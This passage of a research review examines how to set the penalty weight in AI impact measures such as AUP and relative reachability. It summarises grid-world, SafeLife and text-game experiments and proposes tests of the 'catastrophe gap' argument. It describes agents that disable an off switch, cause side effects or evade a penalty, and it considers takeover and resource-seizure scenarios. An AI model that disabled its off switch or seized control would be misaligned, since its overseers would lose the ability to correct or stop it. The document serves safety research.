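Their proof assumes that κ exists and doesn't show that any particular measure provides it for catastrophes. They also say that their method, which adjusts the weight after observing losses, is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. Proving that a measure provides κ would require a definition of catastrophe that doesn't refer to the measure, such as Turner's idea of destroying many agents' ability to get what they want. The proof would also have to cover helpers, persuaded people, groups of agents and restrictions that an agent places on itself. Naiff and Goel propose studying whether capable agents can bypass each measure, and whether anyone can prove that they can't, in simplified worlds that the agents observe only partly and model imperfectly.

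Without a proof, researchers could search such worlds for the catastrophe with the lowest measured impact by rewarding AI agents for finding it. One catastrophe that scored about as low as useful work would show that the measure fails in that world. If increasingly capable agents searched many different worlds and never found a catastrophe below ten times the impact of useful work, designers would have evidence for relying on Turner's factor of ten, at least for the kinds of catastrophe that those worlds allowed.

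## What experiments that vary the penalty weight have found

Researchers have trained penalized agents at many weights, but only in simulated worlds where the worst outcome is something like a broken vase or a disabled off switch. In most of these worlds, at least one weight let the agent do its job while causing little or no harm. How wide the range of good weights is remains much less clear, because the researchers usually wanted to compare impact measures. They often tried several weights for each measure and reported results only for the best one.

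Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested relative reachability against several rival measures in grid worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the agent a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and it loses part of that bonus if it breaks something. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, penalized named behaviors such as walking into lava. Choosing the weights for those penalties is a similar problem, though they are not impact measures. The table also includes the two AUP studies by Turner and colleagues.

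| Experiment | Success | Harm | Weights tried | Runs per setting | Weights that met both aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, five grid worlds | Reaching a goal or rescuing a vase | Cornering a crate, hitting a person, disabling an off switch and others | A sweep, with 0.67 as the default | 50 | 0.67, in four of the five worlds |
| Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability | Reaching a goal or rescuing a vase | Cornering a box, breaking the vase, taking a diner's sushi | Eight, from 0.1 to 300 | 20 | At least one, for the better designs |
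| Krakovna and colleagues, future tasks | Reaching a goal or collecting coins | Breaking a vase, trapping boxes, taking a diner's sushi | Eight, from 0.3 to 1,000 | 10 or 50 | At least one, for agents that calculated the bonus exactly |
| Turner and colleagues, SafeLife | Building patterns of gray cells | Disturbing green cells | 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 | 15 | 0.1, and perhaps 0.5 |
| Roy and colleagues, one penalty | Reaching a location | Looking away from a marker more than 10% of the time | Seven, from 0.1 to 10 | 1 | 0.1 to 2 |

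The widest range, a factor of 20, comes from the study that did not use an impact measure. Among the studies that did, the one by Turner and colleagues came closest to mapping a whole band. In their crate world, side effects returned at small weights, and the agent never finished at weights above 1. They concluded that designers can "seemingly" lower the weight until the agent becomes effective, and Turner's theorem later supported this procedure.

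### Safe routes that cost almost nothing

The crate world makes a safe band very likely. The agent has to push a crate out of its way, and the quickest route wedges the crate permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent values a reward 0.4% less for each step of delay, so if the detour takes two extra steps, the safe plan is worth about 99.2% as much as the harmful one.

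The ratio condition then implies that a band exists if the harmful plan has just 1% more impact than the safe one. If it has 10% more, the upper edge of the band is about 12 times the lower edge. If the harmful plan instead scored twice as much as the safe one, a 10% difference in impact would give no band.

The other grid worlds are similar. In the box world that Krakovna and colleagues used, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, so two extra steps lower its score by only 2 points. In their sushi restaurant, the harmless route is as short as the harmful one. These worlds are good for testing whether a measure registers a particular harm, but poor for testing the catastrophe gap argument. That argument concerns plans that earn much more reward than the useful ones, as seizing the Earth's resources would for a paperclip maker.

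### Measures for which no weight worked

Some measures failed at all eight weights. One of them, unreachability, scores how hard it would be to return to a comparison state, such as the starting position. In the box world, the agent can't restore the starting position after either push, because even the harmless one leaves it on the wrong side of the box. Both pushes get the maximum impact score of 1, so the agent took the shorter, harmful route. Relative reachability instead measures how much of the world becomes harder to reach. Pushing the box into a corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, and with this measure the agent took the safe route.

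In the sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. When measures such as relative reachability compare the present with the starting state, they penalize the agent if the diner eats the sushi. The agent can avoid that penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This takes no extra time, so any penalty weight above zero favors it. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time and scored 0.8 out of 1, while the penalized agent scored zero even at the best of the eight weights.

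Lindner and colleagues describe a more serious case of the same kind in a thought experiment. An AI runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases 2 units of poison, another releases 10 units of harmless oxygen, and both have a task score of 0.8. The AI shuts the plant down at penalty weights above 0.4 and releases the poison at every lower weight.

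The grid world failures are direct evidence that the safe band can be empty because of the impact measure, even when a harmless and useful plan exists. Krakovna and colleagues could fix these failures because they knew which harms to look for.

### Choosing a weight without seeing the harm

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues picked the best penalty weight using a performance score that the agent never received. The score measured whether the agent had done the job safely, as well as whether it had done the job at all. Designers of a powerful agent would have no such score for a catastrophe that nobody had thought of.

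The 2020 study by Krakovna and colleagues used a more realistic rule, choosing the highest of eight weights at which the agent still earned its full task reward. Designers can apply this rule without knowing what the harm is, and it selects the same weight as starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent is useful.

The rule worked perfectly for agents that calculated the future-task bonus exactly. It worked less well for agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network, which had to earn only 90% of the full reward. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode:

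| World | No bonus | Exact bonus | Estimated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two coins and two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three coins and three boxes | 3 | Not feasible | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory in the last world, so only the estimate might work for larger problems. The estimate prevented most of the damage, but if the cornered box represented a catastrophe, a rate of 0.22 per episode would be far too high. Changing the weight would not fix this, since the next higher weight reduced the agent's reward too much and a lower one would generally allow more harm. For these agents, probably none of the eight weights both removed the side effects and kept the agent useful.

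### The off-switch test

Disabling an off switch is closer to Turner's idea of catastrophe than breaking a vase is, because it gives the agent power over its designers. In the grid world that Turner and colleagues built for this test, the switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within the first two steps.

The first AUP formula failed at every weight up to 1 because it compared each action with doing nothing for a single step. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to change very little. If the only auxiliary goal is staying on, the measured impact of disabling the switch is 1, whereas the impact compared with being off is 250 at the discount factor used in the experiment. At weights above 1, the agent left the switch alone only because the goal was no longer worth reaching.

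Turner and colleagues solved the problem by having the agent look further ahead. They gave a planning agent a perfect model of the world and had it compare the results several steps later, by which time inaction would have led to shutdown. At a weight of 0.67, the agent left the switch alone and avoided the harm in the other four worlds.

Turner's revised formula lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.125, even though it still looked just one step ahead. The agent received no penalty for finishing, so the penalty came from following its best plan on the way to the goal. A threshold of 0.125 for a reward of about 1 implies a total impact of about 8, which matches eight steps with an impact of 1 each. If the impact does add up this way, a longer path to the goal would lower the threshold further, although disabling the switch would be no more dangerous.

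The agent had no harmless way to earn a reward, so the test shows only the lower edge of a band. A smaller reward that the agent could collect before the shutdown would have shown the upper edge too.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test that supports AUP's penalty on gains. When they measured impact against a world where the agent had never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch even at the best penalty weight, while agents penalized for both gains and losses did not.

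### SafeLife

SafeLife is the most complex world in which Turner and colleagues tested AUP. It has billions of possible states, random events and many opportunities for damage, whereas their earlier grid worlds had dozens of states and one side effect each. They scored the damage by how much the positions of the green cells at the end of an episode differed from what they would have been without the agent.

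One study varied the penalty weight on one of its easier tasks, with five runs on each of three sets of levels. At a weight of 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an unpenalized agent and did just over half as much damage. It was more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights. The study tested no weights below 0.1, so the results don't show how low the weight can go before the benefit disappears.

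The same weight also worked, to varying degrees, on tasks for which they had not tuned it:

| Task | Damage compared with an unpenalized agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version (used for tuning) | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

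This is some evidence that a weight can carry over between similar tasks, since the agent never froze. But protection varied widely, even within one task at the same weight. Damage in that task was 28% of the unpenalized level in the main comparison and just over half in the sweep. Turner and colleagues note that results seem sensitive to which levels the generator produces.

They also changed the weight in the opposite direction from the one Turner recommends. The weight started at 0.001 and rose steadily to its final value, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early learns to do nothing. An agent trained this way in the real world would face almost no penalty early in training, and Turner and colleagues warn that AUP agents can still make serious mistakes during training.

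### Several penalties at once

Roy and colleagues found that fixed weights become much harder to choose when there are several of them. Their agent had to reach a location while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight and trained one agent for every combination:

| Penalties | Agents trained | Agents that met every requirement and did the job well |
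|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Most |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two successful pairs were 0.1 for the marker with 2 for lava, and 0.25 for the marker with 1 for lava. Part of the difficulty is that the lava obstructs the task much more than the marker does. A finer search might also have found good combinations between the grid points.

These results count against a likely response to the catastrophe gap argument's problems, though not directly against the argument itself, since an impact penalty has only one weight. If one impact measure misses helpers and another misses accidents, designers may want to penalize both, and would then have to choose two weights. Even AUP's average over auxiliary goals includes a decision to weight every goal equally.

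Roy and colleagues recommend that designers state how often a behavior may occur and let the training algorithm set the weights. The algorithm raises a weight while the agent breaks the corresponding rule and lowers it while the agent complies. When they also required success at the task, their agent satisfied five behavioral rules at once. But the algorithm relies on violations to find the right weights.

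### Language-model agents and a weight that adjusts itself

The same idea appears in a more recent successor to AUP. Overman and Bayati update the weight on their overseers' penalty after every step:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, one fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.095, and one harmless action lowers it by 0.005.

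A grid-world experiment compared the adjusting agent with one whose weight was fixed at 0.2. Animals were common in summer and scarce in winter, and an agent did harm when it stepped onto an occupied square. On a 70-step summer walk, the fixed-weight agent had a harm count of 88, compared with 61 for the adjusting agent. On a winter walk, the fixed-weight agent was too cautious and at one point stood still for 33 steps. Over five episodes of 1,000 steps, both agents did harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjusting agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent 62. The best weight seems to change with the seasons in this world, although adjusting it brought only a modest gain.

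They then tested the method on text adventure games, where a weaker model's ethical judgments constrained a stronger model. Harm meant an ethical violation that the agent could have avoided. In one game, ten runs of 100 steps at each setting gave these averages:

| Accepted rate of harm | Actual rate | Highest weight reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 0 | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
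| 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | Not applicable | 35.0 |

The agent lost no reward at the 15% setting but lost more than a quarter of its reward at the 5% setting. In a second game, it lost about a fifth of its reward even at the 15% setting. Overman and Bayati also found that the method kept harm close to the accepted rate when they secretly told coding agents to insert security flaws.

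This is a practical way to set the weight when mistakes are ordinary, but it cannot replace a safe band that designers know in advance. The weight in the games started at zero, and at the 5% setting it takes at least nine harmful actions to raise it to 0.8. If the first harmful action is a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to adjust the weight.

### What a penalty does to a trained agent

Turner's theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, but he now thinks a trained system may not be trying to maximize reward. He compares reward to a learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly each training example changes a neural network. In this view, a reward strengthens the computations that led to an action, and a penalty weakens them.

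An agent that plans with the formula applies the weighted penalty to every plan it considers, including a catastrophe it has never tried. For a trained network, the weight only changes what the agent learns from the actions it took in training. An agent that never tried to seize control during training never received a penalty for it, however high the weight was. Whether it would avoid seizing control later depends on how it generalizes from smaller penalties, which the theorem does not cover.

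The experiments include both exact maximizers and agents that fall short of that. In the 2020 grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues confirmed that the agents with the exact bonus had learned the best possible policy, so the theorem's reasoning about exact maximizers applies to them. The SafeLife agents were not all exact maximizers. On one task, the penalized agent earned 11% more reward than the unpenalized one, which would be impossible if the unpenalized agent had maximized that reward perfectly. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster by guiding it toward good behavior. The need to raise the weight gradually also fits Turner's later view, since an exact maximizer would respond only to the final weight.

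A trained agent might therefore behave badly at a weight that is safe according to the theorem, or behave well at one that is dangerous according to the theorem if it never learned to find the catastrophic plan. Designers would have to find the safe band for trained systems by experiment, and experiments so far have found its lower edge by allowing the agent to cause the harm.

### An experiment that could test the argument

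Researchers would learn more from worlds in which a harmful plan earns twice or ten times as much as the useful one. They could then check whether a safe band appears where the ratio condition predicts. The worlds should offer several routes to disaster, including a takeover, a powerful helper and a simple accident. People who did not design the impact measure should choose these routes, so that its designers cannot build the gap into the test.

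The researchers would also need many more weights and runs. After 50 runs without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of one is still almost 6% per run. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such runs at each weight. Covering a millionfold range of weights in steps of 25% would take 62 steps, or about 18,600 runs. That is easy in a grid world, but in SafeLife it would take roughly 149,000 hours on a graphics processor, at the eight hours per run that Turner and colleagues reported.

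The most useful part would be a blind prediction. One team would see only the weights at which the agent behaved well and would have to predict the weight at which catastrophes begin. A second team would then lower the weight in the simulation until one happened. If the predictions held up in unfamiliar worlds and with increasingly capable agents, designers would have some basis for choosing a weight in settings where lowering it until a catastrophe happened would be too dangerous. If the first team's predictions were often too low, designers who relied on the same method could choose a weight that permits a catastrophe.
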